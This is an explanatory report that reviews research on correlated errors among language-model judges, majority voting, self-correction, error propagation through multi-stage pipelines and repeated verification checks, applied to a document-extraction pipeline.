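The effective number of votes describes variance, but a majority vote's accuracy also depends on how the errors combine. Kohli therefore simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The table compares that simulation with the real panel on MNLI and three other tasks. SNLI is the same kind of task as MNLI but uses different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

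| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Simulated independent vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best single judge beat the panel. However, a developer would need gold labels to identify that judge, and the best judge on MNLI was a different model from the best on RewardBench.

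On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, so on 29 of the 51 they chose the same one of the two wrong labels. About 9% of unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

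### What item difficulty explains

Kohli's simulation lets each judge's error rate vary with an item's difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. This variation explains only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% with three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten.

Kohli's result shows that human disagreement explains little of the overlap, but it doesn't rule out shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, which depends on how many programs fail on an item rather than how hard people find it. A sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for every model, and Kohli's adjustment wouldn't account for that. The result therefore can't separate a shared misconception from an item that is hard for models in general.

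Some of the errors are also debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Disputed items don't fully explain the shared errors, because the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. A dose printed in a report is less open to dispute than most of these sentence pairs, so the agency's figures could differ in either direction.

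Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the models. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled human answers, without following individual people across items. The gold labels came from the same people. If most of them shared a mistake, it became the gold label and did not count as a human error, so the comparison favours people.

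### Larger panels and a product catalogue

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models on the same three sentence tasks. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges on every task. These results imply an average phi of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than in Kohli's panel, which is why the extra models added little. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.68 votes.

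Li and colleagues also compared the models with humans without relying on a single gold label. The 32 models reproduced the spread of all 100 human answers per item as closely as 2.3 randomly drawn human answers would for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. These values are higher than the effective votes partly because the comparison accounts for which label each judge chose, while phi treats all wrong labels alike.

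*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested a task closer to the agency's checking stage. Models read product descriptions in four languages and decided whether the text supported a stated attribute, such as a colour, contradicted it or left it open. The study combined seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 3, with three prompts to make 21 judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

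Even so, the majority vote was right on 95.0% of products and beat every individual judge. Unanimous answers were also more reliable than in Kohli's test. A reviewer overturned none of the original labels on 100 items where all 21 judges agreed with the label, compared with 12 on 300 items where the judges were split. The difference from Kohli's test may be because a product description usually makes the right answer clear, while many of Kohli's sentence pairs can be read in more than one way.

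The true results may be somewhat worse. Language models also generated the products and their original labels, and Scarinci and colleagues sent an item to an expert only if most of the judges disagreed with the original label. An error shared by the generating model and most of the judges would usually count as correct, which hides some of the correlation between the models' errors.

### Models from the same family

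Kohli compared models within and across families (groups of related models from one company), as did Scarinci and colleagues. In Kohli's MNLI test, phi averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs, and the difference was about twice as large on RewardBench. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from different companies, and the highest phi was 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest was 0.16, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

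Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel to seven judges and 1.93 effective votes. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have given 2.09 effective votes, so the best models from different companies had more correlated errors than the panel as a whole. This is consistent with the effect of accuracy that Kim and colleagues found.

Changing the prompt reduces shared errors less than changing the model does. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the labels, the panel was still worth 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. For the product attributes, three judges from different families reached 91.8% with one prompt each, while a single family with three prompts reached 89.9%, so using different families gave a small gain of about two percentage points.

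### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A test of newer models also found strong overlap in their wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

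The 87% is hard to compare with the 60% on HELM without knowing how Manrique and colleagues averaged it. Suppose five models miss a question and four of them choose the same option. The most popular wrong option then has 80% of the wrong answers, but only six of the ten pairs of models match, or 60%. If only one model misses a question, the most popular wrong option automatically has 100%. If the 87% is an average of these shares, the overlap may be much closer to HELM's than it looks.

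A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote at that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

Similarity between models' answers was again related more to their ability than to which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared errors because the grouping used all answers, including correct ones, and two accurate models often agree because both are right.

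Models can fail on the same questions without sharing a misconception. Some of the hardest questions were about a document that the prompt didn't include, and others depended on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data.

### Few wrong answers or many?

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because each question has only a few wrong options. If so, two models' wrong answers to open questions should match less often, unless both models repeat a common misconception or guess a typical value.

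Comparing the two leaderboards gives a rough test of whether models pick wrong answers at random. HELM questions have three wrong options, and most HuggingFace questions have nine. Random picking would make the matching rate 62% lower on HuggingFace. The measured rate was only 30% lower, although the leaderboards also used different models and questions.

If two models choose independently among m equally attractive wrong answers, they pick the same one with probability 1/m. Under this formula, the observed match rates correspond to about 1.7 wrong options on HELM and 2.4 on HuggingFace. Adding options makes matches less common, but most of the added options seem to attract few models.

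How strongly models favor the same wrong answer varies a lot between questions. In Bradley's study, all 37 models missed the same 160 questions, each with ten options. If they had chosen at random, the most popular wrong option would have received about 23% of the answers on a typical question. Its actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. On some questions most models chose the same wrong answer, while on others they split among several, much like the scattered false rules in Krestnikov's experiment.

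A model can also choose a listed option because of its wording. Bradley took nine three-option questions about short passages, removed the passages and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options shuffled. On each of three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. For one of them, it still preferred that answer when Bradley also removed the question and left only the options. The model might never have given that wrong answer to an open question.

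Benchmark designers sometimes also select for shared failures. Alansari and Luqman (2026) built much of *HalluScore*, an Arabic test of false statements, by trying candidate questions on several models and keeping those most likely to produce errors. Models' errors would tend to overlap more on questions chosen this way than on ordinary documents.

How often open answers match also depends on how detailed they are. An invented reference to a journal article needs authors, a title, a journal and a year. If two models matched on each of these four parts half the time, independently, the whole reference would match only about 6% of the time, so comparing the references would usually expose the invention. But both models might cite their references for the same false claim, and a stage that compared only the claims would find agreement.

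Models can give similar answers even when they aren't choosing from a list of options. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited by Kohli, found something similar for open-ended prompts. These studies don't measure shared errors, because creative tasks have no single correct answer.

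How often two models make the same mistake probably depends on how many wrong answers they are likely to give, rather than on how many are possible. A long trial registration number, unlike the dose of a common drug, has no typical value for models to guess, so two models that misread it should seldom produce the same wrong digits unless the scan makes a 3 look like an 8.

### A different model or a better one?

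Choosing models for accuracy can lead to different decisions than choosing them for dissimilarity. Kim and colleagues explored this with a simulated job market based on their résumé scores. In one version, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those may have been poor candidates, so the shared rejections were not necessarily all errors.

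In another version, each employer could hire only one person. Employers were best at hiring the strongest applicants when they used the newest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their better individual judgement outweighed the loss of variety.

Choosing the most accurate models doesn't always produce the most accurate panel. In Kohli's test, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, although it was more accurate than several judges that stayed. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with less similar ones. They could always increase both variety and accuracy this way, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. They measured these gains on the same items they used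 to choose the replacements, so the gains on new items might be smaller.

For a single check, the choice of model depends on what the agency does with disagreements. Suppose extraction fails on 10% of reports and the agency is considering two models to redo the extraction. One fails on 8% of reports with a phi of 0.6, and the other fails on 12% with a phi of 0.16. These correlations are close to the extremes that Kohli measured. Over 200 reports, the more accurate model would fail together with extraction on about 11, and the less accurate one on five or six. But the less accurate model would also be wrong on about 18 reports that extraction got right, while the more accurate one would be wrong on about five. If a person reviews every disagreement, the less accurate model could be the better choice. If the checking model's answers automatically replace the originals, the more accurate model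 leaves fewer errors.

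## What happens to an error when the next stage receives it?

A stage that continues or revises earlier work can pass an error on, correct it or replace it with a different error. It can also introduce an error into correct input. Models that revise answers usually leave wrong ones unchanged. Stages also fail on input that contains no error when an earlier stage has left out something they need. In one set of experiments, such omissions lowered accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

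Only repairs and spoiled inputs change the number of wrong items. If a share a of the inputs is right, and the stage repairs a share r of the wrong inputs and spoils a share h of the right ones, then

share right afterwards = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Suppose 171 of the agency's 200 lines are correct when they reach a stage that revises them. If the stage fixes 30% of the 29 wrong lines and spoils 5% of the correct ones, it fixes about nine lines and spoils about nine, so accuracy barely changes. Correct lines outnumber wrong ones by about six to one, so the stage helps only if it is more than about six times as likely to fix a wrong line as to spoil a correct one.

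Replacing one error with another leaves the total unchanged, but the difference between input and output at least marks the item as doubtful.

### Changed answers that are still wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured how often models change an answer during *debate* and *self-correction*, and how often the new answer is right. In debate, three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and may then revise their own, for five rounds in all. In self-correction, one model answers and then reviews its own answer.

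The questions came from four tests: GSM8K (school word problems), the harder part of MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics), AIME (a demanding school mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives the results for debate.

| Model and test | Answers changed per round | Changed answers that ended wrong | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
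| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 12% | 94% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, MATH-500 | 13% | 80% | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 9% | 79% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 8% | 67% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21% | 84% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 3% | 73% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 1% | 64% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 2% | 53% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

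Most wrong answers survived each round. Gemini, for example, got 31% of the GPQA questions wrong at first but changed only about 2% of its answers per round, so more than 90% of its wrong answers stayed the same. GPT-4.1 changed its answers about seven times as often as Gemini on MATH-500, although the two models had similar accuracy. It also changed them more often in self-correction, so debate alone doesn't explain the difference.

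Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a detected error. This is a loose definition because a model can change its answer by chance or write the same number differently. For example, their scoring counted a switch from 12π to 37.7 as a change.

They conclude that more rounds or more copies of a model can't improve accuracy while most changes end wrong. That doesn't follow, because changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. If every change were to an answer that was already wrong, accuracy would rise even if 94% of the changes ended wrong. On AIME, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended wrong, yet its accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that voting among the three copies produced much of this gain, since most of it came in the first round of revision.

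Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes turned a right answer wrong, but their own figures for self-correction imply a far higher share. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 changed 21.65% of its answers, and about a third of those changes ended right. Accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so more than a third of the changes must have turned a right answer wrong.

Out of 1,000 answers, that means about 217 changes, of which 74 turned a wrong answer into the right one. Since the number of right answers still fell by 20, about 94 right answers must have been lost. If the model changed all of these, 43% of its changes made a right answer wrong, and only about 49 replaced one error with another. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read would also lower accuracy, but Nilayam and colleagues kept these below 6%, too few to account for all 94 lost answers.

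In this case the model's main problem may have been changing correct answers rather than failing to fix wrong ones. If so, it needs to make fewer changes. Asking for more careful corrections would help with the wrong answers it fails to fix.

### How often would a fresh attempt fail?

A high failure rate among changed answers doesn't show that the earlier answer misled the model. Questions a model has already got wrong are harder than average, so a second attempt would often fail even if the model had never seen the first.

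Suppose a test has 60 hard questions, which a model gets right 10% of the time, and 40 easy ones, which it gets right 95% of the time. Its first attempt will be wrong on about 54 hard questions and two easy ones. If it tries those 56 again from scratch, it will get about seven right and 49 wrong, a failure rate of 87%. This is near the top of the range that Nilayam and colleagues found, and here it comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions, which is the same for both attempts.

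The table fits this explanation fairly well. The two highest failure rates belong to a very small model and to the hardest test, where a second attempt had the least chance of success. A researcher could test whether seeing the earlier answer does any harm by giving the model the same questions again without it and comparing the results, but Nilayam and colleagues did not include this comparison.

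Their results also come from tests with one short correct answer and from models that answered without extended reasoning (they switched Gemini's off). The results may not apply to tasks like summarization, where a revision can be partly right, or to newer reasoning models, which may be better at deciding when to revise.

### Do most failures start with the first stage?

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) followed errors through three stages. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing the planner's output, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in different combinations.

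As planner, GPT-4o was wrong on 11% of programming questions, 29% of logic questions and 40% of standardised exam questions. Gemini was wrong on 1%, 15% and 7% respectively. Later stages changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 1.9% of questions, while the best executor, Claude, corrected a wrong answer on 10%. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of whether the pipeline fails.

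This conclusion partly reflects how Barrak assigns blame. If all three stages give a wrong answer, Barrak attributes the failure to the planner. But some questions may be too hard for all three models, so the executor and critic might have answered them incorrectly even without a planner.

Final accuracy across different model combinations gives better evidence that early errors do harm. On the 283 logic questions, Gemini alone was right 84.5% of the time. When it acted as critic after GPT-4o and Claude, the final answer was right 80.6% of the time, which is 11 more errors. Gemini probably accepted some wrong answers that it wouldn't have given by itself, and these are inherited errors in the strict sense. However, the difference is small, and Gemini's instructions differed between the two cases.

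The choice of later models also mattered. On the logic questions, GPT-4o's first answers were wrong 28.6% of the time. The final answers were wrong just as often when GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, but the rate fell to 19.4% when Claude and Gemini filled them. But a model can sometimes correct its own errors. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's first answers were wrong 40.5% of the time, and the rate fell to 22.8% for the final answers when GPT-4o filled all three roles.

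### Notes that are correct but incomplete

Suppose a report states that blood pressure fell by 12 points with a drug and by 4 with a placebo, and the extraction stage outputs only "12 points, 4 points". Both figures are right, but the output doesn't show which group each belongs to, so the summarising stage may report the drug's advantage over the placebo as 12 points instead of 8.

Omissions like this make separate tests of the stages misleading. Suppose extraction scores 100% because its gold labels cover only the figures, and summarising scores 95% on complete notes written by people. The product rule then predicts 95% for the pipeline. If a third of the real notes leave out the groups, and the summarising stage guesses right on half of those, the pipeline's true accuracy is 80%. This can happen even when the stages share no bias. Phi can't be used to detect the problem either, because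 it is undefined when a stage scores 100%.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. They ran two versions of each pipeline on the same mathematics problems. In one, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also received the original problem, which they call *re-grounding*. The model, stage instructions and output length limit were the same in both versions, so the difference in accuracy is the loss caused by withholding the original problem from later stages.

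The tests covered 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems each from MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. In a four-stage pipeline, models solved fewer problems when later stages couldn't see the original problem, and the loss was statistically clear for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. The largest loss was 40.5 points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems when later stages could see the problem and 15.0% when they couldn't. A newer model, Gemma 4 12B, still lost 37.0 points.

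Re-grounding also makes the input longer, so Bu and colleagues tested whether length alone would help. They gave three models a version of each GSM-Hard problem with nearly every word blanked out but the layout intact. Accuracy fell by half a point to one point. Showing half the words barely helped, probably because most problems can't be solved if an essential part is missing.

The 40.5 points may still overstate the harm from the missing information, because a stage that can see the problem can also ignore the earlier stages and solve it from scratch. That would correct their mistakes as well as fill in their omissions.

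Changing one instruction gave clearer evidence of missing information. In a three-stage pipeline, one stage had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". When Bu and colleagues also asked it for "every relationship stated between them", Gemma 3's loss on MATH-500 fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. The loss fell for all nine models they tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The later stages still had no access to the original problem, so the improvement came only from the more complete list.

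For the agency, the equivalent would be to have the extraction stage return each figure with the group, dose and comparison it belongs to. The gold labels would also have to include those details, or a test of that stage would not show the improvement.

### Which stage should see the source again?

Showing every stage the original source can take a lot of computation when the sources are long. Bu and colleagues therefore tested pipelines in which one stage dropped the relationships, and re-grounded either that stage or the next one. Re-grounding the next stage worked better for all seven models on both sets of problems. For Gemma 3 on MATH-500, it recovered 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 for re-grounding every stage.

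Re-grounding the stage that dropped the relationships lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. The extra context didn't help because the stage still had instructions to write only a list of quantities, which left out the relationships.

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict, from the wording of the instructions, which stages' performance would drop most without access to the original problem. They fixed their predictions before running the tests, and most were wrong. To find out which stage needs the original problem, a developer will probably have to give it to one stage at a time and compare the results.

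Even with re-grounding, the pipelines usually did worse than a single call that read the whole problem. In the main four-stage design, the re-grounded pipeline beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. A developer with short inputs may do better not to split the task, but the agency can't avoid splitting it if its 200 reports don't fit into one call.

The size of the loss may also be specific to mathematics, where a missing relationship often makes a problem unsolvable. On a task with letters instead of numbers, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. Bu and colleagues warn against assuming that their figures apply to other kinds of pipeline.

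Re-grounding can't prevent errors that come from the source itself, such as a faint decimal point that both stages misread.

### Two stages that fill the same gap

Missing information can also make errors correlated. Suppose an extraction stage passes "dose: 5", without a unit, to one stage that writes a summary and another that fills in a table. If both assume milligrams but the original report listed the dose in micrograms, they make the same error even though neither receives the other's output. Comparing the summary with the table would not reveal the error, because the two agree.

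Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, argue that many pipelines rely on an assumption that rules this out. Developers often draw a task as a diagram of subtasks, with arrows showing which outputs each subtask receives. They then assume *conditional independence*, meaning that once you know what a subtask received, learning that it succeeded doesn't help you predict whether the others did. In the example, both stages received "dose: 5", but a mistake in one still makes a mistake in the other more likely because both depend on the same missing unit.

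Yao and colleagues say that this assumption often fails in practice, because nobody can check the intermediate answers against the truth while the system is running. Their alternative, SeqCV, runs the subtasks in order and gives each one all the earlier answers that passed a check. It accepts a short piece of text only if several different models support it. Otherwise it discards the text and splits the subtask into smaller parts.

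They report that SeqCV improves accuracy by up to 30% over existing systems. That figure is the best case and reflects several changes combined, so it doesn't measure how much the broken assumption alone reduced accuracy. The check can also fail when models share errors. If most models assumed milligrams, they would support the wrong dose, and SeqCV would pass it to every later subtask as verified.

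### Models that see their own past errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found another way one error can lead to more. They gave models a list of many common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got almost every first step right.

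Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If it had been 99% accurate at every step, half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes after 68 turns.

Sinha and colleagues counted a step as right if the model added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their step accuracy therefore does not count errors carried forward from earlier steps. To test whether past mistakes cause new ones, they rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

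The models were less accurate when the record of earlier turns contained more errors. This effect is called *self-conditioning*. It may happen because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the errors increased.

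Reasoning prevented the effect in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. In their reasoning, the models didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers didn't solve the problem completely.

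Self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs were free of mistakes, though, because a run has already failed by the time the conversation contains one of the model's own mistakes. The first mistake in a run must have another cause, such as the growing length of the conversation, which lowered accuracy even when the earlier steps were all correct.

Self-conditioning matters more when each item counts separately. If the merging stage writes 200 lines in one response, an early mistake could make later lines less accurate, even if they concern unrelated trials. Starting each stage in a fresh conversation also limits this problem. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning not only in sums but also in more realistic tests, including online shopping and simulated household tasks.

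### Does the risk of failure change during a long task?

A simpler model of long tasks assumes that the risk of failure is constant. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to explain results from METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI systems can complete. METR describes the length of a task by how long it takes a person. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of ending the attempt, an AI system has a *half-life* h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

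P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

A system that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This calculation applies the product rule to minutes of human work instead of stages.

The single half-life model predicts that a system reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports an 80% length between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% length, so success declines more gradually with length than the model predicts.

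A possible explanation is that systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ord himself adopted this view in February 2026, after others had fitted more flexible curves to the data. But Zhao proves that the curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The system then reaches 50% success at about 34 minutes and 80% at about seven minutes, a ratio of nearly five, which is within METR's range. The risk is constant within each task, but it seems to fall over time because the longer attempts that succeed are nearly all on tasks with the four-hour half-life. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of shared difficulty for programs.

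Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks evidently differ a lot in difficulty, even when they take people the same amount of time.

Zhao then compares two curves, one showing how often a single run succeeds and the other how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task involve as much risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the two runs should both succeed as often as the single run does. If the risk falls during a task, the task on which a single run succeeds equally often should be longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it should be shorter.

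In METR's data, no model's matching task was clearly more than twice as long, so Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the matching task was clearly less than twice as long, which points to a rising risk. Support was weaker in the newer release, where three of five models showed the same pattern when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, and none of ten did when he used all runs but only tasks that people had actually timed.

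The method assumes that repeated runs of a task fail independently and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is similar for long and short tasks. Zhao can't verify either assumption from the data.

A rising risk could mean that errors build up during a task, as they do when a model sees its own mistakes. It could also mean that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than the time people need, without any error affecting a later step. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths and planting errors in some runs to see how often the system recovers.

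## Can a later stage catch the errors of an earlier one?

A later stage can catch many of an earlier stage's errors, but repeating the same check helps much less than it would if the checks made independent errors, because errors that pass one check tend to pass the next. This is true even of the simplest checking stage, which accepts or rejects an output without changing it. The *false-accept rate* of such a stage is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

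### Four searches of the same document

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) describes EVE, a system that lists the sensors and actuators (parts such as motors and valves) mentioned in a patent. Safety engineers need complete lists because they can overlook a hazard if a part is missing. EVE asks a model for the whole list up to four times, with a different prompt each time, and combines the answers. It then asks up to four more questions about each listed part and keeps the part if at least half of the replies support it.

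Chen and Fleming claim that omissions fall exponentially with the number of searches. If search i finds a given part with probability pᵢ, they calculate the chance that all M searches miss it as

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_M)

This multiplication is the step that assumes independence, meaning that a search is as likely to find a part that earlier searches missed as it is to find any other part. But a part that the patent mentions only in passing is probably harder for every search to find.

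Their claim about false entries has the same weakness. They cite a standard bound for majority votes that holds only if the replies are independent. If each of m replies is wrong with probability e, below one half, the vote is wrong with probability at most 2 × exp(−m(1 − 2e)²/2). For four replies that are each wrong 20% of the time, the bound is also too loose to be useful, because it guarantees only that the vote is wrong less than 98% of the time.

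EVE was tested on patents with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the average share of parts found with the share that independent searches would have found.

| Searches | Parts found | Parts found if independent | Share of missing parts that the last search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 66% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 88.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 95.9% | 23% |
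| 4 | 92.1% | 98.6% | 15% |

The second search did almost exactly as well as independence predicts, perhaps because the prompts approached the patent in different ways. For example, one asked for sensors named in the text and another traced the control loops. The third search found only 23% of the parts still missing, and after four searches the model had missed more than five times as many parts as independence predicts.

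Chen and Fleming attribute this levelling off to the ambiguity of natural language. They may be right, but if so, the searches aren't independent, because an ambiguous description is ambiguous in every search.

Combining four lists also collected many false and duplicate entries, and only 16.9% were correct. Four validation questions per entry raised this to 73.8% but lowered the share of parts found from 92.1% to 81.4%, so validation lost about one in nine of the parts that the searches had found. The paper presents validation as increasing the share of parts found, because it compares four searches with validation to a single search without it.

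### Which errors survive several checks?

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes outputs that must pass several correlated checks. In Han's model, each wrong output has its own false-accept rate, α, which is the probability that a check accepts it. If the extraction step reads a faint 2.5 mg as 25 mg, which is the usual dose, α might be 0.9. If it reports a dose of 900 grams, α might be close to zero.

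Han assumes that repeated checks of the same output are independent once α is known. This suits repeated calls to one model with some randomness in its answers. A wrong output then passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of all wrong outputs that survive is

mean of αᵏ

Assuming full independence would give (mean of α)ᵏ, which is smaller than the mean of αᵏ whenever α varies and there are two or more checks. The two-check case uses the same mathematics that Eckhardt and Lee applied to two programs.

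Suppose a share p of outputs is right at the start and the checks never reject a right one. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then

p / [p + (1 − p) × mean of αᵏ]

In Han's main example, half of the outputs are right, the mean of α is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. With these settings, a wrong output that has already passed j checks passes the next one with probability

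(0.7 + j) / (2.33 + j)

In this calculation, the first check accepts 30% of wrong outputs, the second accepts 51% of those that reach it, and the next three accept 62%, 69% and 74%. Multiplying the five rates gives 4.9%, so about 25 of 500 wrong outputs pass all five checks. If the checks' errors were independent, each check would accept 30% of the wrong outputs that reached it, and only about one of the 500 would pass all five.

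| Checks | Accepted answers that are right, if independent | Accepted answers that are right, if correlated | Wrong outputs left from 500, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 150 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 77 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 48 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 25 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 9 |

When the same checker is run repeatedly, later passes catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even though the checker hasn't changed. The first pass removes most of the obvious errors, so later passes mainly receive errors that this checker tends to miss. A catch rate measured once, on a fresh set of errors, therefore overestimates what a second or third pass will catch.

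Going from five checks to ten would divide the number of surviving errors by about 400 if the checks were independent, but it divides it by less than three in the correlated example.

A checking stage may have *blind spots*, which are kinds of error that it almost never catches, however often it is asked. If 50 of the 500 wrong outputs have an α of exactly 1, all 50 survive any number of checks. With 500 right outputs, the share of accepted answers that are right cannot exceed 500 out of 550, or 91%. Catching the other 450 errors more efficiently would reach this ceiling sooner but not raise it.

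These numbers are all synthetic. Han chose the settings and tested the method on simulated verdicts, so the example shows how much correlation could matter but doesn't measure its effect in any real model.

### When more checks do harm

Real checks also reject some correct outputs. In another of Han's synthetic examples, a check accepts correct outputs 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30% of the time. The acceptance rate varies among correct outputs too, and few of them are almost certain to pass.

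Of 500 right and 500 wrong outputs, about 91 right and 25 wrong ones pass five checks, so 79% of the accepted outputs are right. After twenty checks, about five right and three wrong outputs remain, and the share that are right is 62%. This share starts to fall at the sixth check, which accepts about 78% of the remaining wrong outputs but only 76% of the remaining right ones.

If checks were independent, repeating a check would help every time, as long as it accepted right outputs more often than wrong ones. When checks are correlated, that condition guarantees only that the first check helps. The effect of many checks depends on whether the outputs that nearly always pass are mostly right or mostly wrong.

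Atypical items could make this problem worse. Suppose a report uses a dose of 2.5 mg, but 25 mg is more common. A checker that relies on its prior may repeatedly reject the correct dose and accept 25 mg. Requiring more acceptances would then remove correct but surprising findings and keep errors that look ordinary.

Han suggests that this matters less when the pipeline replaces each rejected output with a new attempt, because rejecting a right answer then only causes a delay. Retrying gives the agency more accepted lines, but the same proportion of them will be wrong if the new attempts contain the same mix of right and wrong answers and face the same checks.

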